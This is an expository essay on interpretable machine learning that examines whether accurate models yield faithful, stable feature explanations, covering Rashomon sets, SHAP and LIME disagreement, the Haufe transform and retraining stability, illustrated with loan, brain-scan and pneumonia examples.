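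If the bank's model predicts the share of a loan each applicant will repay to within 10 percentage points, and a surrogate is within 5 points of the model, the surrogate is within 15 points of the truth, and usually closer. If the two differences are unrelated, the surrogate's error is √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11 points. If they partly cancel, the surrogate can be more accurate than the model.

This guarantee covers the surrogate's predictions but not the features it uses. As in the earlier bank example, a surrogate can imitate a model that uses savings by using income instead. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.99, the surrogate can get within 0.14 of the model, on a scale where savings have a standard deviation of 1. If repayment depends on savings, the surrogate will predict it almost as well as the model does, while wrongly showing that both the model's predictions and repayment depend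 on income.

An explanation can also be wrong about the model but right about the world by accident. If the model predicts repayment from income, a surrogate that uses savings instead is unfaithful, even if savings are the feature that really affects repayment.

### What accuracy implies about a linear model

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, work out how much accuracy implies in the simplest case. Suppose the outcome really is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, y = w·x + ε, where each feature has an average of zero. A fitted model uses slightly different weights, and Δw is the true weights minus the fitted ones. The model's error on a new case is then Δw·x + ε. To get the expected squared error, square this and take the average. The noise is independent of the features and averages zero, so the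 cross term disappears, leaving:

expected squared error = Var(ε) + E[Δwᵀ Cov(X) Δw]

Var(ε) is the variance of the noise, which no model can remove. The rest is the excess error, which comes from having the wrong weights. It depends on Cov(X), the table of variances and covariances of the features. E is the average over the training samples that could have produced the fitted weights.

Suppose repayment depends only on savings, so the true weights for savings and income are (1, 0), but the fitted model's weights are (0, 1). Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Then Δw = (1, −1) and the excess error is 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ).

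| Correlation between savings and income | Excess error of the backwards model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

Predicting the average for everyone would have an excess error of 1. When the features are uncorrelated, the backwards model does worse than that, and anyone who checks its accuracy will see that something is wrong. At a correlation of 0.99, it is almost as accurate as the true model. If the features and noise are normally distributed and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the bank would need about 400 test applicants for the difference between the two models' errors to reach twice its standard error, compared with about a dozen if the features were uncorrelated.

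Accuracy can still reveal some mistakes when the correlation is 0.99. A model with weights (0, −1) is as far from the true weights as the backwards model, but its excess error is 3.98 because it predicts that people with high incomes and savings will repay less. Chen, Ooi and colleagues show that errors in the weights matter more in directions where the features vary more. Savings and income mostly rise and fall together, so accuracy shows whether the model has the effect of their sum right, but very little about how to divide that effect between them.

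The formula can also support a claim about the weights. If the features are uncorrelated and the excess error is 0.02, the squared errors in the weights add up to 0.02, so no weight is off by more than about 0.14. At a correlation of 0.99, both weights could be off by 1 with the same excess error. The bank can use this only if it knows how much of the model's total error is noise, which it usually doesn't. It also has to assume that the true relationship is linear and that the model has all the relevant features.

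Accuracy is therefore better evidence if the test data lack the correlations found in the training data. If the bank tries the backwards model in a country where savings and income are unrelated, the model's excess error rises from 0.02 to 2. High accuracy there would be much stronger evidence than high accuracy on another sample of the original applicants.

Murdoch and colleagues recommend testing fidelity with artificial data. A researcher generates the data from a known rule, trains a model until its predictions are nearly perfect, and checks whether the explanations recover the rule. They reason that such an accurate model has probably learned some aspects of the rule, so its explanations can be checked against them. But if the features are strongly correlated, the model may have learned a different rule, and an explanation that described it faithfully would fail the test. The researcher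 can reduce this risk by making the features independent.

### Features that only cancel noise

An accurate model can give a large weight to a feature that has no relationship with the outcome at all. Chen, Ooi and colleagues give a toy example to introduce a correction that they credit to Haufe and colleagues. A researcher wants to predict intelligence from the strength of two connections in the brain, as a scanner records them. Head movement distorts the scan, so the recordings are:

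- connection 1 = intelligence − motion
- connection 2 = motion

Adding the two recordings gives intelligence exactly, so the most accurate model assigns each a weight of 1. Connection 2 records only head movement, and adding it cancels the distortion in connection 1. Someone who reads the weights as facts about the brain would wrongly conclude that connection 2 is as closely related to intelligence as connection 1.

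Feature attributions have the same problem. If intelligence and motion are unrelated and equally variable, a person who is one unit above average in both has a value of 0 for connection 1 and 1 for connection 2. Interventional SHAP attributes the whole prediction to connection 2. Observational SHAP, which is supposed to reflect the data better, still attributes half to it. Both attributions are faithful to a perfectly accurate model, since the prediction for this person would be wrong without connection 2. But it would be a mistake to conclude that connection 2 has anything to do with intelligence.

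*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports that models trained to read real brain activity, too, often give weight to sources with no relevant signal, only because this cancels noise they share with other sources.

The correction, called the Haufe transform, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's predictions. In the toy example, connection 2 gets a value of 0 because motion is unrelated to intelligence. For a nonlinear model, the transform gives only the best linear summary.

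Accuracy does support this kind of explanation. If the model's predictions are within d of the outcome, a feature's covariance with the predictions differs from its covariance with the outcome by at most d times the feature's standard deviation. But a researcher who has the outcomes can calculate the feature's covariance with them directly, without a model.

The transform is also a poor guide to how the model works. When savings and income have a correlation of 0.99, a model that uses only savings gets scores of 1 for savings and 0.99 for income, and a model that uses only income gets the reverse. A regulator who wanted to know whether the bank used income could hardly tell the two models apart from these scores. The transform measures which features rise and fall with the predictions, so it is more useful to a scientist than to an auditor.

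### Accurate predictions from misleading patterns

Some patterns hold throughout the data but fail when people use the model. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its developers trained it on records of 14,199 patients so that a hospital could give priority to high-risk patients. The model added together a separate curve for each feature and terms for pairs of features, so the researchers could read it directly. They found that it treated asthma as a sign of *lower* risk.

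Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had treated the patients with asthma in the records aggressively. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the others. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given patients with asthma low priority and withheld the care that had kept them alive.

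Here the explanation was faithful and the model was right about the records. It would have been a mistake to treat the pattern as a fact about asthma that would hold under a different admissions policy. The faithful explanation also exposed the danger, as it did with the newsgroup classifier that relied on email headers. If accuracy were a test of fidelity, that classifier's high score would have equally supported an explanation that named "God" and one that named "Posting", though only the second was correct.

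Patterns like the email headers are often called shortcuts. They predict the answer in the available data, but not because of anything that makes the answer correct. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes how accuracy rose over the previous decade because researchers searched through ever more complicated models, and the most accurate ones often solved their tasks in bizarre ways. Image models, for example, may use details that people can't see, or rely on textures that people treat as secondary. D'Amour notes that one might instead have expected shortcuts to become rarer as models improved, because a model that imitates nature closely enough might have to copy its inner workings.

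This shows that accurate models can use shortcuts, but not that they are more likely to do so than less accurate models. Still, held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts, so a high score on them can't rule shortcuts out.

Training several models and looking for disagreements may not reveal a shortcut either, because all the models may learn the same one, as *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) points out. A better approach is to test the model on data where the shortcut should fail, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tried the newsgroup classifier on ordinary websites.

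### Why the best predictor may not be the best explanation

Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, argues that the problem with shortcuts goes beyond flaws that better training could remove, because the most accurate model available is often deliberately unrealistic. The fallacy is to use a model built for prediction as an explanation of the world without considering what its builders sacrificed for accuracy.

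Models chosen for predictive accuracy can leave out small effects. Suppose income has a true weight of 0.1 and is unrelated to the other features, and the noise has a variance of 1. With 50 applicants, the estimate of income's weight has a variance of about 1/50, so including income adds about 0.02 to the prediction error. Leaving it out adds only 0.1² = 0.01. The model without income predicts better, but anyone who concluded from it that income doesn't matter would be wrong. With 1,000 applicants, including income adds only about 0.001, so the best predictor includes it. This fits Del Giudice's observation that the conflict between prediction and explanation tends to be milder in large datasets.

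The LASSO, a common method, makes this trade automatically by penalizing large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This often improves predictions even if most of the features have some effect. Del Giudice therefore warns against treating a short list of features as a discovery, since the method tends to produce one regardless of how many features have an effect.

His clearest example is a study by Luo and colleagues, who trained a model to tell men's brains from women's by the shape of the cortex, with 97% accuracy. They then mapped the regions with the largest weights and reported that the main differences were in the frontal and limbic lobes. But the model's design assumed that only a few regions mattered, so it would probably have produced a sparse map even if the differences were spread across the brain. Overall brain size could also account for much of the accuracy in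 such studies, which is usually over 90% but falls to 60–70% when researchers control for total brain volume.

More data don't always help. Suppose that repayment depends only on savings, and that income has a correlation of 0.8 with savings. The bank takes incomes from tax records, which are exact, but applicants report their own savings, with random errors as variable as the savings themselves. The most accurate linear model then gives income a weight of 0.59 and reported savings a weight of 0.26. No amount of data will change this, because income predicts applicants' actual savings better than their own reports do. More generally, Del Giudice points out that one feature can be a stronger predictor than another simply because it was measured more precisely.

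Del Giudice extends the warning to surrogate models. The surrogate that best imitates a model may do so by simplifying it in misleading ways. This seems less serious than the problem with data about the world, because the tester can get as many outputs from the model as needed and they usually contain no noise, so there is less reason to drop small effects. But a surrogate has to be simple enough to read, so it may have to leave some of them out anyway.

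Predictive models can still be useful for explanation. Del Giudice accepts that a conclusion drawn from one may be true, and that a method that assumes only a few features matter can work well when that assumption holds. He also suggests fitting one model for prediction and another for explanation. Sepehrband and colleagues did this for differences between men's and women's brains, and found regions that helped the predictive model but showed no significant difference by themselves. Del Giudice thinks these regions may be involved in complex interactions and deserve further study. Another possibility, as in the toy example with head movement, is that the model was using them to cancel noise.

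### Evidence that connects the model to the world

If accuracy on held-out data isn't enough, we may also need evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Sullivan (2022), who calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it is the main obstacle to learning from a model. Sullivan's example is Schelling's model of segregation, a simple simulation that shows how individual preferences about neighbours could produce segregated neighbourhoods. The simulation is easy to understand, but it explains a real city only if there is evidence that these preferences actually drive segregation there. Conversely, Sullivan holds that people can learn from a model without fully understanding its inner workings if the evidence for the link is strong enough.

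Del Giudice is less optimistic about opaque models. He grants that very large ones may represent a phenomenon accurately, but thinks they do so in too convoluted a form to have more than limited value as explanations. The disagreement is partly about what someone wants to learn. If a model can tell men's brains from women's, a researcher can conclude that the scans contain information about sex without looking inside the model. To say which regions differ, the researcher still needs a faithful explanation, despite Sullivan's argument, as well as evidence that the model's reliance on a region reflects a real difference.

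Sullivan and Del Giudice agree that the evidence has to include more than a good score. In the pneumonia case, the additional evidence came from doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Del Giudice recommends explicit reasoning about causes, because no measure of a feature's importance to a model can distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) builds this into a grading system with five tiers. The lowest tier includes predictive and descriptive accuracy, two criteria from the 2019 framework that Yu co-wrote. The higher tiers require review by independent experts, stable explanations that different specialists understand the same way, and success on many datasets. The top tier requires new experiments to confirm what the explanation suggests.

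One method that reaches the top tier, Generative Causal Testing, starts with a model that predicts how a small region of the brain responds to language. It finds the phrases with the strongest predicted responses and summarises them as a hypothesis, such as that the region responds to descriptions of places. A language model then writes new stories about that subject, and researchers check whether the region responds to them in people being scanned. This is a much better test of a claim about the brain than accuracy on old scans, because the hypothesis could easily have failed. Results varied between regions.

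### What low accuracy shows

A model's low accuracy is no reason to doubt an explanation of *the model*. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad wolf classifier, and the explanation that it relied on snow was correct. People debugging a model often need explanations most when its predictions are poor.

Murdoch and colleagues say that if a model fits the data badly, what it suggests about the world is unlikely to be accurate. That is a reasonable default, but the cause of the bad fit matters. In the linear formula, the total error is noise plus the excess error from wrong weights, and a poor score doesn't show how much comes from each. If savings explain 9% of the variation in repayment and luck explains the rest, a model with exactly the right weight for savings would still predict badly.

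Comparing models can help to tell whether errors come from noise or from a pattern the model missed. If another model predicts much better from the same features, noise can't account for all of the weaker model's errors. This is the sound part of Breiman's argument. Logistic regression made only about five fewer mistakes than the rule that everyone survives, while the random forest made about thirteen fewer, so the records contained a pattern that the regression had missed. If every model does badly, the outcome may be mostly noise, or the features that matter may be missing from the data.

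A model that predicts only slightly better than other models can still lead to discoveries. Murdoch and colleagues say that explanations of less accurate models may be useful but particularly need outside checks, such as an extra experiment. Sanchez and Yu describe a study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The researchers predicted the mass of the heart's left ventricle from genetic variants, using a version of random forests designed for weak signals that was only slightly more accurate than other methods. Heart specialists then reviewed the genes and gene combinations it had picked out, mixed with decoys so that the specialists couldn't simply approve the model's choices. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five findings they tested.

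Five findings are too few to establish a success rate. Sanchez and Yu developed their grading system partly from experience with this family of methods, so the high grade these methods received isn't surprising. But the experiments are strong evidence for the four findings, regardless of how well the model predicted.

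## What if equally accurate models give different explanations?

Suppose the bank trains ten models on the same repayment records. All ten predict about equally well, but SHAP ranks savings first for some and income first for others. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model. The bank still can't use the explanations to decide whether savings or income matters more to repayment, because it can't choose between the models based on accuracy.

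Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter in different ways.

### The Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give the idea a formal definition. The researcher chooses a class of models F (such as all linear models), a reference model f_ref that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is every model in the class that predicts almost as well as the reference:

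R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}

E[L(f)] is the model's expected loss, its average error on new cases. A larger class or a looser tolerance can only add models to the set.

Correlated features enlarge the set of about equally accurate models because shifting weight from one feature to the other barely reduces accuracy. Suppose repayment depends only on savings, and the bank tolerates an extra squared error of 0.02. In a linear model, at most 0.1 of the weight can shift from savings to income if the two are uncorrelated, but all of it can if their correlation is 0.99.

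### Reporting a range of importance

Fisher and colleagues propose measuring a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set. They start with *model reliance*, which is how much a single model's loss grows when a feature becomes useless:

MR(f) = loss after scrambling the feature / ordinary loss

To scramble income, the tester gives each applicant the income of another applicant chosen at random. A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on income, and a value of 2 means scrambling income doubles the model's loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest value among models in the Rashomon set.

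In the bank example, suppose the noise in repayment has a variance of 0.5. If savings and income have a correlation of 0.8, reliance on income ranges from about 1 to 1.15, so no good linear model depends on it much. At a correlation of 0.99, reliance ranges from about 1 to 4.8, so some good models ignore income and others depend on it heavily.

A regulator could see from the bottom of this range, which is about 1, that the bank could switch to a model that ignores income and lose almost no accuracy. If the bottom were well above 1, every good model in the class would rely on income. If the top were close to 1, the bank could drop income whichever model it preferred.

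Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They couldn't inspect the system, so they fitted a broad class of models to the scores it had given people in Broward County. They concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which is hard to check without access to the system.

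The range also covers only the chosen class of models. A feature that every good linear model needs may be unnecessary to a neural network. Fisher and colleagues describe computing the range for neural networks as an open problem. Scrambling incomes creates unlikely applicants, so they offer a version that exchanges incomes only between people with the same savings. This version measures how much a model relies on information in income that savings don't contain.

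### Do better models settle the question?

The Rashomon set may not shrink as models become more accurate. For a fixed class of models, a stricter standard of accuracy can only remove models from the set. But the gains in accuracy that D'Amour describes came from searching larger classes, which contain more ways to predict well.

D'Amour supports this with a study he conducted with 39 colleagues. They trained several copies of the same system, usually changing only the random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their results varied much more on "stress tests", sometimes ten times as much. For example, image classifiers differed in how well they coped with pixelated pictures, and medical imaging models differed in how much the type of camera affected them. This is strong evidence that accuracy on ordinary data doesn't determine how a network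 works. It is weaker evidence that the Rashomon set *grows* as accuracy rises, because the study didn't compare older systems with newer ones.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that attributions differ even between two networks that predict the same class for the same input. Loosening the accuracy threshold for including networks added many more of them but hardly changed how similar their attributions were, particularly for images. This suggests that picking only the most accurate networks would not make their explanations agree much more.

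More data can make explanations agree more closely. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model on samples of different sizes from five public datasets. SHAP explanations of the best models varied a lot with fewer than 128 cases and became more alike as the samples grew. This is compatible with D'Amour's argument, because a larger sample rules out models that fitted a small one by luck. But when two features are nearly identical, the bank may need a very large sample to tell which one matters.

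### Comparing explanations with a known truth

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, studied what happens when researchers treat explanations of a model as facts about the world. They first reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, researchers drew conclusions about the real outcome, such as why customers leave, and not just about the model's predictions. The figure was 16.1% in leading journals.

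They then simulated 81 datasets, so that they knew the true rule behind each outcome. The datasets covered every combination of three settings for four properties: the number of features, the strength of correlation, the number of squared terms in the rule, and the number of interactions between features. They compared explanations with the truth in two ways:

- **Direction alignment:** change one feature and check whether its score moves in the same direction as the true outcome. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve.
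- **Strength alignment:** rank the features by their importance to the model and by their importance in the true rule, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

SHAP and LIME both did well on average, with SHAP doing better. But in the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, and so did LIME's direction alignment. A researcher with one real dataset has no known truth to check an explanation against, so they can't tell from a good average whether their own explanation is accurate.

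Wang and colleagues found that more accurate models had better explanations. They trained models in four bands of accuracy between 70% and 90%, and each 5-point increase in accuracy raised SHAP's direction alignment by 0.104 on average. This is a large effect, since the difference between guessing and a perfect score is only 0.5. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to match the world.

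"Necessary" is too strong a word in general. The simulated outcomes contained very little noise, and the weaker models were trained with less data or different settings, so low accuracy meant that a model had missed part of the rule. In noisier data, a model can have low accuracy even if it has learned the whole rule.

There is better evidence that predictive accuracy is not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, and used SHAP to rank each model's features by importance. In a dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. That difference was unusually large. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

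Correlation between features reduced alignment the most, partly because of how the datasets were built. At the highest correlation setting, one feature was an exact copy of another, so no amount of data could have shown how the true rule divided its weight between the two.

Averaging the explanations of all ten models did not solve the problem. The paper reports the effects inconsistently. In its main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but in its appendix, averaging made SHAP's direction alignment significantly worse and improved LIME's strength alignment. Serious errors remained in both accounts. D'Amour gives a reason to expect this: averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer. If only savings affect repayment, but half of the bank's models use savings and half use income, the average gives half of the credit to income.

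### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when good models disagree about the order:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
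- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.)

Suppose the bank buys credit scores from two agencies, A and B, that are equally accurate and equally variable. If someone swapped the two columns of data, the statistical patterns would stay the same. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Training produces a model whose output is 0.7A + 0.3B, so agency A matters more to it.
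2. Swapping the two inputs gives 0.3A + 0.7B. Since the agencies are interchangeable, this model predicts just as well, and another training run could have produced it.
3. A complete ranking must put one agency first, say A. A stable ranking must then put A first for both models.
4. A ranking that is faithful to the second model must put B first, which is a contradiction. The same thing happens if the ranking starts with B.

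The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof never uses correlation, although they present the theorem as a result about correlated features. Two uncorrelated features with exactly equal effects would also be interchangeable. Correlation matters because it lets good models disagree by more. If the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5, using 0.7 and 0.3 adds 0.08 to the squared error when the scores are uncorrelated, but only 0.0008 when their correlation is 0.99.

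The theorem is also about strict rankings. If a model gives agency A a weight of 0.501 and agency B a weight of 0.499, a faithful ranking has to put A above B. Reporting that the two agencies matter about equally can avoid the contradiction.

The bank can choose which property to give up. If it gives up stability, it can describe each model exactly, but retraining may reverse the order of the features. For two interchangeable features, this happens up to half of the time.

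If the bank gives up completeness, it can report ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend a method called DASH, which trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's SHAP importance. The bank would report a tie when the average difference between two features is small compared with its variation from model to model. To have at most a 5% chance of putting two features in the wrong order, it needs about

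M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

models, where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is how much the difference varies between models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If Δ is 0.15σ, the bank needs about 120. On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%.

Giving up faithfulness gains the least. The bank could always list A before B, but that ranking, though stable and complete, would be wrong for about half of the models. Caraker and colleagues show that the best fixed answer for an interchangeable pair is a tie, which means giving up completeness instead.

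### Is agreement between models evidence?

Agreement between models might be a reason for confidence in their explanations. Wang and colleagues tested this on their simulated datasets by measuring how similar the ten best models' feature rankings were and how often the models made the same predictions. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with alignment to the truth.

| Method | Models agree on | Direction alignment | Strength alignment |
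| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | Feature rankings | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Feature rankings | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

When models agreed on which features were important, their rankings were usually close to the true order. Agreement was a much weaker sign that an explanation had the direction of a feature's effect right. Agreement on predictions was almost no guide to whether the importance ranking was correct.

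These results may make agreement look more reliable than it is on real data. The simulated datasets included every feature in the true rule and had little noise, so there were few mistakes that all the models could share. In the earlier brain-scan example, accurate linear models would all agree that the connection recording only head movement is important, though it has no relationship with intelligence. Accurate models of the pneumonia records would probably also all treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

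Agreement between models is evidence for a claim to the extent that the models would have disagreed if the claim were false. Agreement between ten models trained on one hospital's records is weaker evidence than agreement between ten trained on records from hospitals with different policies.

Models of the same kind may also agree on an explanation for reasons unrelated to the world. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) looks at pairs of models that make the same predictions but rank the features very differently, and argues that the class of model determines the explanation. If so, agreement between a linear model and a random forest is more informative than agreement between two random forests.

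### Is agreement between methods evidence?

The bank could also explain one model with several methods and trust whatever they agree on. This is common practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, their order and whether each effect was positive or negative. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods.

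Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions.

On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs strongly disagreed. For a linear model, this follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the bank's score is 2 × income + savings, and an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 4. The gradients are 2 for income and 1 for savings, so income ranks first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 4, which puts savings first.

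| Method | Income | Savings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, from a baseline of zero | 2 | 4 |

The first two methods measure how much the score changes for each extra unit of a feature. The other two measure how much each feature contributes compared with having none of it. All four are correct, so the disagreement doesn't mean that one has failed. On a linear model, the two methods in each pair do the same calculation, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

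Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. People chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent, and that one explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, only 2 suggested measuring fidelity to resolve them.

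*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This may help people who find conflicting explanations confusing, but agreement produced this way is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

### Checking disagreements by running the models

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) used metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when nobody knows a program's correct output. It checks whether outputs have the right relationship to one another. For example, if an explanation ranks income above age, changing income should affect the model's prediction more than an equal change in age.

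Researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine ratings, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best model's. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then tested SHAP and LIME explanations of these models on 50 inputs from each dataset.

LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 wine models on practically every input. But in 20% of cases, changing that feature affected the prediction no more than changing the feature LIME ranked lowest. The rank correlation between LIME's scores and the measured effects was only 0.31. So the models' explanations could agree almost perfectly about the top feature without being very faithful. Spieker and colleagues do not establish whether one feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models.

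SHAP ranked different features first for 10–12% of pairs of models. If these differences are real, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This was not the case for 76% of these pairs on the house data and 66% on the wine data, about the same as would be expected with random scores. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of the differences come from the explanation method, not from the models.

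That may be true, but this test can also fail when both explanations are correct. Suppose an applicant is 1 unit above average in income and 3 above average in savings, and the bank has two linear models:

| Model | Weight on income | Weight on savings | SHAP for income | SHAP for savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

SHAP correctly ranks income first for the first model and savings first for the second. But the second model is more sensitive to both features, so the pair fails the test. A fairer test would move each feature to its average to compare the contributions SHAP measures.

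Sometimes different explanations reveal a real difference between models, one that may not show in their behaviour until conditions change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studies policies, which are programs that choose a series of actions. A formal check confirmed that the policies it describes behaved identically in their original environment, but their feature attributions differed. When the environment changed, their behaviour diverged.

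### What disagreement counts against

When equally accurate models give different explanations, that is a reason to doubt what any one explanation suggests about the world. If one model relies on savings and another on income, and both predict repayment equally well, neither explanation alone can show which feature matters to repayment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set", which is the set of models that predict about equally well.

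Disagreement between the explanations of two models isn't evidence that either explanation is wrong about its own model. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ when the models work differently. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender for whom the main factor in the explanations is either income or the ratio of debts to income, depending on the random seed used in training. They call a compliance report based on such an explanation a coin flip. Chance may determine which model the lender ends up with, but there is still a fact about which features that model uses.

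An average over many models can therefore mislead an applicant. Suppose the bank refused the applicant using a model that relies on income, while 24 others that it trained but never used rely on savings. Averaging all 25 explanations would put savings first. A scientist might find that informative, but it would be a false reason for the refusal, and US credit rules require the actual one. Caraker and colleagues accept that a stable ranking and a faithful one serve different purposes. They suggest reporting a deployed model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, to people who are debugging it.

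The applicant may still have a reasonable complaint if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. That complaint is about how the bank chose its model, so a more faithful explanation wouldn't resolve it.

Two methods can also disagree about a *single* model. Because both explanations describe the same model, either at least one is wrong or they measure different things, as gradients and integrated gradients do. The bank can often find out which is the case by changing the relevant features and running the model.

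Running the models isn't enough to test a claim about the world. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might affect whether a restaurant survives, then used a separate method designed to estimate causal effects.

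## Do more accurate models have more stable explanations?

*Retraining stability* is how little an explanation changes when someone retrains the model on a different sample of the data. It matters most to people who want to learn about the world. If a bank retrains its model on other borrowers' records and income moves ahead of savings in the explanation, the bank has little reason to think either ranking holds for borrowers in general.

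Accuracy is a fair guide to which *tasks* have stable explanations, at least when the tasks are otherwise alike, but a poor guide to which of several *models* for the same task has the most stable ones. It would be a convenient substitute for retraining stability because most developers already know how accurate their model is, whereas measuring stability means training many models.

### Comparing tasks

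Chen, Ooi and colleagues tested this with brain scans of 5,260 children. For each child, they calculated how closely activity rose and fell together in every pair of 419 brain regions, which gave 87,571 features. They used these features to predict 36 behavioural measures: 16 of cognition, 11 of mental health and 9 of personality.

They sorted the scanning sites into ten groups and put five groups in each half of the data, which can be done in 126 ways. For each split, they trained one model on each half and tested it on the other half, so no child was used to train both models. Accuracy was the correlation between predicted and actual scores. Stability was the intraclass correlation between the two models' importance scores, which is 1 if the scores are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

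Behaviours that were easier to predict also had more stable importance scores. The table shows how strongly accuracy and stability correlated across the 36 measures for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a child's score from the scores of children with similar scans.

| Type of importance | Correlation between accuracy and stability |
| --- | --- |
| Haufe-transformed weights (each feature's covariance with the predictions) | 0.78 |
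| Each feature's own correlation with the behaviour | 0.94 |
| The model's weights | 0.97 |

The 0.94 is the most revealing result because those importance scores don't come from the predictive model, so the model's accuracy can't make them stable. More likely, some behaviours are more closely related to brain activity than others, or easier to measure precisely. That would make them easier to predict and would also make any measure of importance more repeatable. Chen and colleagues suggest both explanations.

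Explanations can be unstable even when their stability correlates strongly with accuracy. The model's weights had the strongest correlation, but their average stability for cognition was only 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the Haufe-transformed weights. Even with about 2,630 children in each half, the model's weights were less stable than Haufe-transformed weights from samples of 200.

### Comparing models on the same task

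An earlier study by Tian and Zalesky had found a trade-off: dividing the brain into more regions made predictions more accurate but importance scores less stable. Chen and colleagues doubted that this was a general rule, and compared four algorithms on the same behaviours. These are their averages for cognition:

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Stability of Haufe-transformed weights | Stability of the algorithm's own importance scores |
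| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| LASSO | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Linear ridge regression was the most accurate model but ranked third for the stability of its Haufe-transformed weights. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how stable a model's explanations are, since the same random forests had a stability of 0.76 with one kind of explanation and 0.01 with another. The second figure was low because each forest had 100 small trees and could use at most 1,500 of the 87,571 features, so chance had a large influence on which ones it used.

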